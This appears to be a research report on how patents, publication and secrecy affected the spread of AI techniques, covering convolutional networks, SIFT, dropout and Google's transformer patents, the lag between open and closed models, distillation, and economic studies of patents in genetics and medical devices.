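AT&T had bought NCR, which made cheque-sorting machines, and from 1995 AT&T sold banks a system that read about half their cheques and left the rest to people. In 1996 AT&T split into three companies. LeCun's research group stayed with AT&T, but the convolutional network patents went to NCR along with the cheque readers, and LeCun says nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was. He considered himself "essentially forbidden" to work on his own invention and turned to image compression. He took up convolutional networks again after leaving AT&T in early 2002, hoping NCR would not notice, and it never did. He says he opened champagne when the patents expired in 2007. That date may be too early,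 because US patents of that age last 17 years from grant or 20 from filing, whichever is longer, so the 1989 patent could have run until November 2009.

NCR's ownership of the patents was enough on its own to discourage LeCun, the person best placed to develop the design. But he also says that neural networks were becoming unpopular anyway. The patents probably explain little of the slow years that followed. Microsoft researchers published work on convolutional networks for handwriting in 2003, while the patents were in force, and networks that the patents did not cover were also out of favour.

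Limited computing power and data explain the slow spread better than patents do. The machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou recalls that a team led by Alex Waibel needed weeks on a supercomputer to train a time-delay network, a close relative of the convolutional network, to tell apart three Japanese speech sounds. Bottou then found a less demanding variant that ran on a workstation, so better algorithms could make up for some of the missing hardware. Data was harder to replace. Bell Labs trained its 1989 digit reader on about 7,300 images, whereas the network that made convolutional networks famous in 2012 learned from 1.2 million.

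The patents expired only a few years before that breakthrough, but the timing can be misleading. In the same period, Nvidia released tools for running general programs on graphics cards (2007) and researchers published ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the 2012 result (2009). Speech recognition helps separate these causes, because from about 2010 speech researchers had great success with non-convolutional neural networks, which AT&T's patents could not have held back. LeCun lists Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu among the companies that came to use his design.

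### SIFT

SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) finds distinctive points in a photograph and describes each one so that a program can recognise it in another photograph taken from a different distance or angle. David Lowe of the University of British Columbia published it in 1999, and the university patented it. The patent's main claim covers the method's core steps, which are to subtract blurred copies of the image from one another, find the extreme points in the differences, and describe the area around each point. Companies needed a licence to use SIFT in products. Researchers used it so widely that Lowe's 2004 paper became one of the most cited in computer vision.

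The patent affected how OpenCV, a free library of image-processing code, distributed SIFT. OpenCV's developers put SIFT in a module labelled "nonfree", and in 2015 they moved it to a separate collection of extra code. They returned it to the main library in July 2020, four months after the patent expired. Anyone could still get the code in the meantime, so the patent did not hide the method or stop people from trying it. But a company building a product on the standard library had to seek out SIFT separately.

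The patent also encouraged researchers to design around it. In 2011 a team at the robotics company Willow Garage published ORB, a faster substitute for SIFT, and promoted it as free from licensing restrictions. By the time SIFT itself became free to use in 2020, fewer people needed it because neural networks had replaced it in many tasks.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units for each training example so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one unit. Geoffrey Hinton and his students at the University of Toronto described it in July 2012. Google bought Hinton's start-up the following year and obtained a patent on dropout in 2016. The patent claims a training method in which units have set probabilities of being switched off for each example.

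The digital-rights group EFF warned that Google could stop others from using dropout until 2032, and that patents on fundamental techniques could fragment development and slow progress. The risk lasts slightly longer than EFF calculated, because the 20-year term runs from the full application of August 2013. However, Google could not get a valid patent in countries that require absolute novelty, because the dropout paper appeared about five months before the first filing.

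Google has not sued anyone over dropout, and the technique became a standard option in PyTorch, the free toolkit from Google's rival Facebook. Many of the largest language models now train without dropout, but for a technical reason. They process most of their training text only once, which makes them less likely to memorise it and reduces the need for dropout.

### Does Google's first transformer patent cover GPT?

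Google filed its first application on the transformer on 23 May 2017 and posted the paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, on 12 June. Because the filing came first, the paper did not count against the application, even in countries with no grace period.

The original transformer translated sentences with two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder builds a representation of each word that draws on all the other words. The decoder writes the translation one word at a time. Google Research's *Transformer* explains that the decoder draws on both the words it has already written and the encoder's output. Both networks use self-attention, which computes a query, a key and a value for each word. It compares the word's query with the keys of other words and mixes in the values of the words whose keys match best.

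GPT models have no encoder. A single stack of layers processes the prompt and then adds one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions, a restriction called masking.

Many people conclude that GPT models fall outside the patent Google obtained in October 2019 (10,452,978). Rapacke Law Group's *What Founders Must Know*, for example, advises start-ups that the patent requires an encoder-decoder design. A product infringes a claim only if it has every element of the claim, or a close equivalent, so this view has to be tested against the patent's first claim.

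| Element of claim 1 | Does a GPT model have it? |
|---|---|
| A network that turns an input sequence into an output sequence | Yes, it turns a prompt into a reply |
| An encoder that produces an encoded representation of each input | Doubtful. Its layers compute a representation of each prompt token, but they are not a separate encoder |
| Self-attention in each encoder layer, with queries, keys and values, in which each input position draws on the input positions | In part. It uses queries, keys and values, but masking stops each position from drawing on later ones |
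| A decoder that receives the encoded representations and generates the output | Doubtful. The same layers read the prompt and write the reply |

Google could argue that a GPT model acts as both encoder and decoder at different times. When a user sends a prompt, the model first processes all of it and stores the resulting keys and values, then uses them to generate the reply. On this argument, the first stage is the encoder, the stored keys and values are the encoded representations, and the second stage is the decoder.

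The argument is weak. US courts usually presume that components listed separately in a claim are separate things, and here the same layers with the same weights would have to serve as both components. Masking is another difference, because an encoder in the original design lets each word draw on the words after it. So the common view is probably right about this patent.

### The later patents

But it is wrong about Google's patents as a whole. An owner with a pending US application can file a continuation, a new application that keeps the original description and date but makes different claims. Google did this repeatedly, and the site Patent Leaderboard lists three further grants under the same title, in July 2020, March 2021 and September 2021.

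The first claim of the July 2020 patent, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), requires a decoder but does not mention an encoder. The decoder must receive a representation of each input, have one or more layers, and at each step apply self-attention to the output positions so far, using queries, keys and values. A GPT model receives a representation of each prompt token and has such layers, so it fits this claim much better than the 2019 one.

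The rest of the patent supports both sides. Claim 7 adds attention between an encoder and the decoder, which implies that claim 1 covers decoders without it, because courts presume that a dependent claim is narrower than the claim it depends on. But claim 2 mentions "the encoded representations" without introducing them, which suggests that the drafter had an encoder in mind. Services running GPT models also have a technical defence, because claim 1 requires an updated representation at every earlier output position at each step, whereas they usually store the earlier keys and values and compute only the newest position.

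A later application from the same family, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), drops the input sequence as well. It claims a method that passes the outputs generated so far through self-attention layers to produce the next one. A dependent claim adds masking, so the main claim must cover networks with or without it. These are the claims as Google published them in February 2022, and examiners often narrow claims before granting a patent.

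Claims this broad are easier to attack. Shazeer and colleagues describe a system with both an encoder and a decoder, and a US court can invalidate a claim if the patent's description does not show that the inventors had invented everything the claim covers. Prior art is also a problem, because the 2020 claim does not exclude older kinds of layer. The examiner considered a February 2017 paper on language models that looked back over their recent output using separate keys and values, and still granted the patent, but a court could disagree.

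Google also has a separate patent family that describes GPT's design directly. Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks*, claim four steps, and a GPT model performs all of them:

- It joins the prompt and the tokens generated so far into one sequence.
- It passes that sequence through several masked self-attention layers.
- It produces a score for each possible next token.
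- It selects one of them.

The first filing dates from October 2017, eight months before OpenAI released its first GPT model, so that model cannot count as prior art. Patent Leaderboard's *Etienne Pot*, a page on one of the inventors, lists six patents from this family, which Google obtained between January 2023 and July 2025. The final claims may be narrower than the published ones. A defendant would probably argue that leaving out the encoder was an obvious step from the transformer paper, published four months before the filing. Google could reply that two of the inventors co-wrote that paper and that US law disregards an inventor's own disclosures in the year before filing, though the paper had six other authors.

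Google's transformer patents did not push OpenAI towards a design without an encoder. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google's first transformer application did not become public until that November.

The same dates could matter in court. A defendant can argue that a patent owner unreasonably delayed its claims until rivals had invested in the technology, a defence known as prosecution laches. Wolfson, Bernhardt and Bostrom (2025), in *Google v. Sonos and Its Patent Prosecution Implications*, explain why Google lost on appeal when it tried this against the speaker maker Sonos. Sonos filed the disputed claims after Google began investing, but the patent family was already public when that investment began, so Google knew what Sonos might claim. The same reasoning would apply to most AI developers, which began building large transformers after November 2018, though OpenAI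 could point out that it started earlier.

### Adoption and enforcement of the transformer

Google does not appear to have sued anyone over these patents by December 2026, which is consistent with its statement that it holds patents defensively. Yet some rivals released transformers with both an encoder and a decoder, including Facebook's BART in 2019 and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper in 2022. These models appear to match the 2019 patent closely, so even its narrow claim gave Google grounds to threaten its main competitors.

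The patents did not visibly slow adoption. USC Viterbi's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (2023) counted more than 60,000 citations of the transformer paper by March 2023, and the leading language models at the time all used the design. Google had helped by releasing its own code, Tensor2Tensor, under the Apache licence, which includes a patent licence. That licence did not cover transformers written from scratch, but many developers wrote their own anyway.

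Google could still decide to enforce its patents. A US patent owner can claim damages for infringement up to six years before it sues, so a lawsuit in 2030 could cover models on sale in 2024.

Other patent owners have started to sue. On 12 November 2026 a Texas company sued Anthropic over patents that it says cover attention in AI training, according to Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter post with an analysis written by ChatGPT, names the company as Flinn and says that it sued OpenAI the same day. The post dates the patent applications to August 2015 and January 2016, before the transformer. A 2014 paper on machine translation had already used attention, and the defendants will probably cite it.

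*OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) describes another suit against OpenAI, brought by Many Worlds 2T Innovations over five patents. *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026) reports that in early December the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had just filed its third patent suit since May against a cloud company. A university, like any patent owner that sells no products, has little to fear from a countersuit. None of these suits has yet shown whether courts will make AI firms pay for a technique or stop using it, but they show that patent owners can sue many years after a technique is adopted.

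### FriendliAI v. Hugging Face

FriendliAI, a South Korean start-up, did enforce its patent on continuous batching, a technique that rivals were adopting. The technique lets a server handle many users' requests to a language model at once with less waste. A server normally generates text for several requests in parallel, adding one token to each at every step. With ordinary batching, it starts a group of requests together and takes no new ones until the longest has finished.

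Suppose a server can handle two requests at a time, and four arrive together that need 2, 10, 3 and 5 tokens. With ordinary batching, the first two occupy the server for 10 steps, because the short one's place stays empty until the long one finishes. The other two take 5 more steps, for a total of 15. With continuous batching, the server checks after each step whether a request has finished and gives its place to the next in line. The third request runs in steps 3 to 5 and the fourth in steps 6 to 10, both alongside the long one, so all four finish in 10 steps. The third user has a complete answer after step 5 instead of step 13.

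FriendliAI obtained its patent in September 2022 and sued Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes open AI models, in a Delaware federal court on 28 July 2023. Akin's *Generative AI Companies Face Off in Patent Infringement Suit* (2023) reports that the suit concerned Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's software for running language models. PatSnap's *FriendliAI v. Hugging Face* adds that the accused products included Hugging Face's chatbot, HuggingChat, and its paid hosting service. The software was open source, so FriendliAI could see from the code how it grouped requests. Private use is much harder to detect, so this kind of patent most affects developers who share their work.

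A year after the suit began, Hugging Face asked the US patent office to cancel the patent. Docket Alarm's *Hugging Face, Inc. v. FriendliAI Inc* shows that the companies settled before the office decided whether to review it. Under the confidential settlement of 8 January 2025, FriendliAI gave up the right to bring the same claim again, and the court awarded neither side costs. MSPoweruser's *Hugging Face & FriendliAI settle zero-dollar patent infringement lawsuit* has a misleading headline, because an order without costs concerns the expenses of the case. Hugging Face may still have paid for a licence.

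Open-source tools kept using the method during and after the suit, including Text Generation Inference and vLLM, a popular server for language models that began at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 Hugging Face also added it to Transformers, its main library. The settlement is evidence about Hugging Face only, since nothing made public gives other developers permission to use the method. No court or patent office ruled on whether the patent was valid, so FriendliAI can still sue someone else until 2041.

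The lawsuit may have had effects that don't appear in adoption figures. Hugging Face paid lawyers for about 17 months, and a smaller developer might have removed the feature instead. But although FriendliAI sued less than a year after its patent was granted, the method was already spreading through free software. To stop a technique at that stage, a patent owner would have to pursue many developers, some of them in countries where it has no patent.

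### The missing comparison

Measuring how much a patent slowed the spread of a technique requires knowing how fast the technique would have spread without the patent, and none of these cases provides that comparison. Transformers spread quickly after 2017, but they might have spread faster without Google's patents.

Comparing patented and unpatented designs does not reliably show whether patents slow adoption, because firms tend to patent what they expect to be valuable. Suppose 80% of labs adopt a patented design within three years and 40% adopt an unpatented one. The patented design may be better, and 90% of labs might have adopted it without the patent. The patent would then have slowed adoption even though the patented design spread twice as widely.

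Projects that patents deterred also leave few records. LeCun's six years away from convolutional networks are known because he became famous and chose to talk about them. A start-up that abandoned an image-matching product over the SIFT licence would have had no reason to announce it. A count of lawsuits would miss decisions like these.

Patents could also have helped some designs spread. Without them, a firm might have kept a technique secret, and fewer people could have used it. Google applied for its patent three weeks before it published the transformer, which is consistent with patent protection making the company more willing to publish but does not prove it. Hinton's team, by contrast, published dropout before anyone had filed for a patent.

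SIFT comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, since OpenCV's developers changed how they distributed it once the patent expired. But that change shows only how the patent affected one library's packaging, and very little about how many products it prevented. The outcomes in the other cases depended heavily on who happened to own the patent. NCR did not understand what it had, Google had reasons not to sue, and FriendliAI was a small firm facing a direct competitor. If the transformer patents had belonged to a company with no products and no reputation among researchers to protect, it might have demanded royalties from every lab.

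The cases are good evidence that a patent on a basic technique need not stop others from adopting it when the owner doesn't try to enforce it. They are not enough to measure any slowdown or to predict what would happen if an owner tried hard to enforce a patent. That would require comparing similar inventions that differ only in whether a patent covers them, and economists have found such comparisons mainly in other industries.

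## How much do publication and secrecy change how fast rivals catch up?

Owners have rarely enforced patents on AI techniques, so rivals have mostly been free to use whatever they could learn. Keeping a method secret seems to lengthen the catch-up lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it, but probably by months rather than years. A shortage of computing power often lengthens this lag more than secrecy does.

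### How a technique reaches rivals

A firm can withhold its papers and model weights, but its techniques also spread in ways it controls only partly or not at all. One is distillation, which here means training a model on another model's answers.

| Route | What the rival gets | Does secrecy close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | The method, in as much detail as the paper gives | Yes |
| Released weights | A working model, usually without the training data | Yes, if the firm also withholds the weights |
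| Staff moves | Know-how, including which experiments failed | Partly, through confidentiality agreements and lawsuits |
| Leaks and gossip | Anything from a hint to a complete set of weights | Partly, through access controls |
| Independent rediscovery | The rival's own version of the method | No |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, without the method | No, as long as the firm sells access to the model |

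Staff moves don't always help the firms that are behind, because researchers move from smaller labs to the leading ones as well as away from them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Publication can also help the leaders, since OpenAI can use a more efficient method that DeepSeek publishes, but DeepSeek cannot read what OpenAI withholds.

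### How GPT-3 and GPT-4 spread

The most detailed history of rivals catching up is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier. He examined GPT-3 and eight similar models, estimated what they cost to build, and asked what had helped or hindered their developers. OpenAI published GPT-3's design in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Seven months later, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. The first deliberate copy of GPT-3 to be shared was OPT-175B, which Meta offered to researchers in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's publication. The only other deliberate attempt Cottier knew of, by the volunteer research group EleutherAI, had not succeeded.

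DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, a year after training it. Counting only public releases would therefore put DeepMind's lag at about 18 months instead of seven.

Computing power held developers back most, followed by expertise. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million on OPT. Better chips account for much of the difference. Spending more on computing could make up for some lack of skill. With about $10 million for computing, a developer needed only about four people with two years' combined relevant experience. With $2 million, it needed talent and equipment that only the top three to seven labs had. These are rough estimates, and the range for GPT-3's cost is $15 million to $130 million.

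Data and algorithms were not serious obstacles, partly because most of the algorithms were public. Cottier therefore had to guess how long another developer would have taken to produce either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling research behind it if OpenAI had published nothing. His guess is about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

The most useful thing Google and DeepMind learned from OpenAI was that a model like GPT-3 was worth building. They already had the engineers, data and chips, but had not realised how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities above every other factor that sped up OpenAI's rivals. A firm that sells access to a model reveals that the model works, even if it keeps the training method secret.

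GPT-4 allows a rough comparison because OpenAI did not publish its method. In late 2023 a contributor to ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, said that no open model came close to GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. But in July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), reports that it reached a score the best closed model had reached only 71 days earlier. It had therefore passed the original GPT-4, then 16 months old.

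Developers of open models thus caught up with the secret model faster than with the published one. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the two cases, and companies then put far more money into language models, so the faster catch-up doesn't show that secrecy helped them. The comparison suggests that a rival's budget can matter more than having a paper to work from.

### Reasoning models after o1

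OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to think before answering, and that results improved with more training and more thinking time. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days by Raschka's calculation.

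In February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1, in which a model attempts the same problem several times and learns from the attempts that beat the group's average. Because DeepSeek already had this method, it is hard to say how much of R1 it worked out by itself and how much it owed to seeing o1 succeed. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

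Several other labs also released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, a strong lab needed very little time once it knew what to try. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the labs' research was further apart than their announcements.

DeepSeek's decision to publish R1's method and weights seems to have increased the number of labs that could follow. The researcher Nathan Lambert says that some Chinese labs with leading models began developing them only after DeepSeek's success (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many needed about six months to come close to the best open models. That is longer than DeepSeek took to respond to o1, but these labs started with less experience. They could also study and learn from R1 itself, so their progress does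 not show how much the paper alone helped.

An earlier case from biology better shows what a rival can do with only an outline. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins, but described the system's design only in general terms. A small academic team published a similar system, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much computing power as DeepMind, so DeepMind's unpublished details explain at most the ten-point gap, and probably less.

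### What happens when a firm releases the weights

Released weights give other people a working model immediately. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) tested whether releasing weights also encourages research. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download.

Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, counted weekly contributions, mostly code changes, by about 6,400 language-model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The comparison group was about 4,800 people who had contributed to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI. Habibi measured each person's activity against their own average before the release, and excluded Meta's employees.

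The researchers' activity fell in the first week, probably because they were trying out the new model, and then rose by an estimated 40% to 140%, depending on the period and the method. These percentages can make the change sound larger than it was, since going from one contribution every ten weeks to one a week is a 900% increase. Habibi estimates that each researcher made about 0.8 extra contributions a week.

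It is also uncertain how much of the increase LLaMA caused. The researchers were already becoming more active before its release, and Habibi had no record of who used it. OpenAI released GPT-4 18 days after LLaMA, but Habibi still found an increase, though a smaller one, when the count ended the day before GPT-4's release. Contributions to public code rose mainly among academics, who could seldom afford to train a large model themselves.

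Weights do not reveal everything about how a developer made them. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the full recipe for its training data. A firm can run and adapt such a model, but it needs its own data and experiments to train a better one.

### How far behind open models are in 2026

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the easiest to measure, because both are publicly available. Raschka takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests, finds the first publicly available closed model to reach that score, and counts the days between their releases.

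On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier, at the start of September. This lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, but it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

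Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives similar lags of about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret, probably because developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. Public tests may therefore understate how far behind open models are in ordinary use.

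Cybersecurity is another area where the lag is longer. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag of the previous version, GLM-5.2, at four months on narrow tasks and seven months on longer simulated attacks. It had measured a lag of six to ten months in earlier internal tests, so open models may be catching up.

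A model that is six months behind can still do harm. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

All these figures compare models the public can use. Raschka points out that labs may have had better models in private for months. If so, the true lag behind the labs' research is longer than these figures show.

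### Knowledge or computing power?

The labs that keep their methods secret also tend to have the most computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of their rivals' lag comes from each advantage.

Suppose a lab develops a new training method. A rival needs 300 units of computing power to find the method through its own experiments, but only 60 to reproduce it from a detailed paper. The final training run takes another 120 units in either case. The table shows how long two rivals need to catch up.

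| Rival's computing power | Method published | Method secret |
|---|---|---|
| 60 units a month | 3 months | 7 months |
| 20 units a month | 9 months | 21 months |

The smaller rival needs 21 months if the method is secret, 18 more than the larger rival needs with the paper. Publishing the method would save the smaller rival 12 of those 18 months, and then tripling its computing power would save the other six. If it tripled its computing power first, it would save 14 months, and publication would then save only four. Secrecy therefore accounts for either two-thirds or less than a quarter of the difference, depending on which change comes first. Secrecy also delays the smaller rival more than the larger one, because the smaller rival takes longer to run each experiment.

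Epoch AI believes that computing power is the most important factor. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, about as long as the general lag Raschka measures, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

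MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that they still have to pay for research even when they copy. That is plausible, but some of those experiments may be original research, which a lab would do even if its rivals published everything.

Amazon's Ergo is a reason to doubt that computing power explains nearly everything. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI computing power, yet its best open model was about three months further behind than the best one from Moonshot, a start-up. Amazon may have given Ergo only a small share of its chips, since it rents out much of its capacity. But it may also have lacked know-how that Moonshot had, or made less use of other companies' models.

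### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese labs

DeepSeek used its own models to show how much capability distillation can transfer. It had R1 write about 800,000 worked answers, around four billion tokens in total, and trained smaller models on them. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 79.8% for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so a small model can learn only part of what a large one can do.

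In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and said MiniMax collected at least 10 million of them. Epoch AI calculates that if each exchange had about 10,000 tokens, MiniMax would have had 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Anthropic competes with these companies, and even if its accusation is right, the amount of data does not show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

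Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different language models overuse to work out which models were trained on others' outputs. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's Gemini outputs. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such comparisons deserve, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models might be trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

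Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation could let a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Models trained this way can do well on tests but worse in general use. Learning to reason across many kinds of task also usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

Secrecy about training methods does not stop distillation. A lab can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or by hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. To prevent it completely, the lab would have to keep its best models to itself or sell them only to customers it trusts, and it would lose revenue.

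### When firms withhold information for safety

Labs have sometimes withheld work because they feared what others would do with it. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He believes the delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, but does not estimate by how much.

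In autumn 2026 the independent evaluator METR examined internal data at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this confidential material could help its competitors move faster.

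Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and indicate which important evidence was missing. Readers know what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasoning. The redactions may slow a dangerous race between developers, but they also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more. If GPT-3 is a guide, the published conclusion may help rivals, because they learn from it that using AI for research pays off.

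The clearest case concerns cryptography. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact discovery dates. Both are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop cryptographic attacks.

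Secrecy is unlikely to keep such a discovery from others for good. Two labs made it independently within months, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Other labs also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, though it does not name the algorithms. The companies could hardly avoid revealing that much, because other organisations need a reason to replace their encryption quickly.

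Secrecy can provide time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027. If the labs' unreleased models had been public in December, and open models stayed six to seven months behind in this area, as they are in cybersecurity generally, an open model might find the same weaknesses by June or July 2027. It could take longer, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. But a closed lab elsewhere could be much closer behind, and organisations that take years to replace their encryption would still be exposed.

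## What do studies of other industries show?

Outside AI, economists have found cases where something close to chance, such as which judges heard an appeal, decided which inventions had protection. These cases reduce the bias that arises because owners tend to patent their most promising inventions. Most are from biology and electronics, and all concern follow-on work, meaning research or products that build on an earlier invention.

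### The human genome

In 1999 the company Celera began competing with the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome, which means reading the order of the chemical units in human DNA. The public project put its data online within 24 hours of producing them. Celera published a draft in 2001 but used contracts to protect the genes that the public project had not yet reached. Anyone could look at the data after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise them, and companies needed a licence to sell products based on them. Drug companies paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year, although it was public knowledge that the Human Genome Project would release the same genes by 2003.

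Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied whether these contracts held back work on the 1,682 genes they covered. She counted papers linking each gene to a trait or disease, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it. Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers between 2001 and 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001, and 3.0% of them had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4%. Part of the gap arose because the public project had sequenced genes of known medical importance first. After adjusting for earlier research on each gene, Williams estimated that the contracts reduced later research and test development by 20% to 30%.

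Her most convincing comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict which group it would be in. For years afterwards, scientists knew less about the genes that stayed under contract for the extra year. The results are consistent with the extra year of restriction setting research back by a year that was never made up.

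Researchers may have switched to other genes, which would make the total loss smaller. Celera may also have sped up genetics as a whole. After it entered the race, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003.

Celera had also applied for patents but obtained few. Sampat and Williams (2015), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, studied whether gene patents had the same effect as Celera's contracts. Laboratories offered tests for 13% of patented genes and 6% of the rest. This difference alone does not show that patents encouraged research, because scientists were already publishing more about the patented genes before anyone patented them.

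Sampat and Williams therefore compared 4,858 genes in successful patent applications with 10,672 genes that appeared only in unsuccessful ones. The two groups attracted similar numbers of papers and clinical trials both before and after the applications. The estimates rule out an effect of more than about 2% in either direction on papers or trials. They are less precise for diagnostic tests, where a fall of up to 17% remains possible.

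A second comparison used the fact that, within each specialised unit, the patent office assigns applications to examiners roughly at random, and some examiners grant patents more readily than others. Genes whose applications went to lenient examiners were more likely to be patented, but they attracted about as much later research as genes whose applications went to strict ones. In the version published in 2019, Sampat and Williams again concluded that gene patents had no important effect on average. Both groups of applications were public, however, so the study cannot show what would have happened if firms had kept their genes secret.

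### Papers that became patents

Biologists often publish a discovery and patent it as well. The paper usually appears first, so other scientists can use the discovery for some time before the patent is granted. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge*, studied 169 pairs of papers and patents. They found that after the patent was granted, citations to the paper fell by 9% to 17% relative to the pattern for unpatented papers in the same journal. The decline grew over time and was greater for authors at public institutions.

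The result now looks weaker because, according to Sampat and Williams, later work by Murray, Stern and a co-author found that it applied only to papers from the journal's first few years.

### Patents that a court cancelled

Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, studied how cancelling a patent affects follow-on work. They examined 1,357 Federal Circuit decisions from 1983 to 2008, 39% of which cancelled at least part of the patent. A computer assigns three judges to each case at random, and individual judges voted to cancel in anywhere from 24% to 76% of their cases, so whether a patent survived was partly luck. Because later applicants must still cite a cancelled patent as prior art, citations to cancelled and surviving patents can be compared.

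Cancellation raised citations from other owners' patents by about 50% on average over the next five years. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that firms were starting new projects rather than reacting to publicity about the case. It also varied a great deal by field:

| Field | Increase in citations after cancellation |
|---|---|
| Medical instruments and biotechnology | 320% |
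| Electronics | 203% |
| Computers and communications | 178% |
| Drugs, chemicals, machinery | No significant effect |

In the three fields with large effects, a product typically combines many patented parts. The effect was also larger where the patents had many different owners. When Galasso and Schankerman analysed each field separately, the results for computers and medical instruments held up, but the result for electronics did not. For medical instruments they could also count products, and they found that companies submitted more new devices to the US regulator after a patent was cancelled.

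Almost all of the increase in citations came from small firms building on large firms' patents. When a large firm (more than 102 recent patents) lost a patent, citations from small firms (about five or fewer) rose by about 520%. Galasso and Schankerman check this against the average increase by multiplying 520% by the share of citing firms that were small (about half) and the share of patents that belonged to large firms (about a fifth), which gives 52%.

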